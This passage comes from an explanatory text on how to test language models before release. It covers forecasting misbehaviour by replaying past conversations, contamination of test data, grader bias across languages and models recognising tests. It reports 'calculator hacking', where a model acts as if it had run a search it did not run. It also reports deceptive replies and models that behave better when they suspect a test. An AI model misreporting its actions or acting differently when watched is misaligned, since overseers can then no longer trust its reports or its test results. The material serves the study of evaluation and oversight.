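A tester who doesn't know which conditions matter can sample actual use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Because the sample has the same mix of requests as the earlier model's traffic, the share of bad replies is an estimate of how often they will occur in use, with no reweighting needed.

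The researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 and fixed the forecasts before looking at its actual rates, although their method included an improvement made after the model's release. They also made forecasts in hindsight for earlier models. When a rate changed by at least half, the forecasts gave the right direction 84% of the time. For the kinds of forbidden content that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation gave the right direction for 92% of such changes, compared with 54% for those prompts.

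The simulation was about as accurate overall as simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, because many rates hardly changed. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

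The researchers separated two sources of error by also regenerating replies to GPT-5.4's own conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, so changes in users' requests did not cause them. The test software differed from the production software, the same setup problem as in ARC-AGI-3. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Tools make the setup especially hard to copy, because a test must not let an unreleased model delete real files. For coding tasks, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses, using the original conversation, a copy of the code from the right date, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A second model, asked to identify the real session in a pair of one real and one simulated, picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the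 simulating model lacked the extra information, this fell to 11.6%.

Random sampling is still likely to miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, as in a stratified test. This helps only if the old conversations can trigger the failure.

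### Which data is really unseen?

A subject-wise split requires a list of the people in the training data. The makers of large language models seldom publish a comparable list of their training texts, so outsiders can't confirm that a test question is new to a model. If 30% of the test questions were in a model's training data, and it answers 90% of those correctly but only 60% of the others, it will score 69%, nine points above its accuracy on new questions.

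One remedy is to test on material published after the developer's stated training cutoff. Da Silva and Eicher found a slightly larger gap between English and other languages on such articles, so memorized English articles are unlikely to explain all of it. But an article published after the cutoff may still be in the training data, since developers may add later material, and new articles can repeat old facts. A customer's private code or freshly written questions are safer, as long as nobody publishes them or uses them for training after the first test.

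### When the grader changes too

A window of sensor data recorded while someone climbs stairs has one correct label, once people agree on what counts as stairs. Testing summaries is harder because many answers are acceptable, so testers rely on people or other language models to judge them, and these judges may be less accurate in one condition than in another.

Suppose a system is right 80% of the time in both English and Swahili. If the grader marks 90% of correct answers as correct in English but only 75% in Swahili, and never marks a wrong answer as correct, the reported scores will be 72% and 60%. The 12-point gap comes entirely from the grader. GPT-5's poor first score in French was partly an error of this kind. To detect such errors, the tester needs reliable people to grade a sample of answers in each condition.

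Using the same grader before and after release can hide the grader's errors. Williams and colleagues used the same grader both times to compare forecasts with outcomes fairly. But if a grader misses half of all deceptive replies both times, the forecast can match the later measurement exactly while both are half the true rate. Their graders also read the model's written reasoning to detect deception, which will stop working if future models reason less openly.

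### Users, models and tools change

Users change what they ask for once they learn what a system can do. As customers come to trust a coding assistant, they may ask for large, difficult changes more often, which would lower its overall success rate. A day full of stairs lowered accuracy for the courier in the same way. Reweighting the test results can account for this if the company predicts the new mix of requests, but not if customers also start asking for larger changes than any in the test. Testing on requests sent to an older model has the same weakness, because people did not ask that model for things it couldn't do.

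Developers also change the model after the test. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), further training recovered 75% to 100% of the accuracy that several models had lost when they received instructions in pieces. A result from before that training would greatly understate the updated model's accuracy in that condition. Other changes can make a model worse. The tester should therefore record the versions of the model, instructions and tools, and retest at least the most important conditions when any of them changes.

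### Recognizing a test

Volunteers who fall onto a mat know that they are in an experiment, and some language models can now work out when they are being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, described a 2025 study with OpenAI. The researchers checked models' written reasoning for signs that the models suspected a test. The rate of such signs rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version from one experimental run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

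This shows that recognition can become much more common during training. The result comes from a single run, so it doesn't show how fast recognition rises in general. It also doesn't show that the model behaved better when it suspected a test, or that it would misbehave in use. The true rate of recognition could be higher than the measured rate, since a model may not write down every suspicion.

The effect on a test score depends on how much behaviour changes. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of cases in ordinary use and in tests it doesn't recognize, but in only 1% of cases in tests it recognizes. If the recognition rate rose from 2% to 20.6%, the measured rate of misbehaviour would fall from 4.9% to 4.2%, and the model would seem to have improved although its behaviour in ordinary use was the same. If it recognized every test, the measured rate would be 1%, and adding more test questions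 of the same kind would make that figure more precise but bring it no closer to 5%.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) state in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend.

Most current tests are easy to recognize. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work into tests and ordinary use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". However, GPT-5.2 was asked directly, and a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted while working. In two groups of alignment tests, GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in its own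 reasoning in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

For the replies generated from real traffic, the study's three measures of recognition were all within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in actual use. Sampling from traffic therefore removes many of the clues, but it can't supply enough examples of rare and dangerous situations, so testers still have to invent them. Testers can run each invented task with and without obvious clues and compare the model's behaviour. A difference would show that the clues matter, but if there is none, the model may still have recognized both versions as tests.
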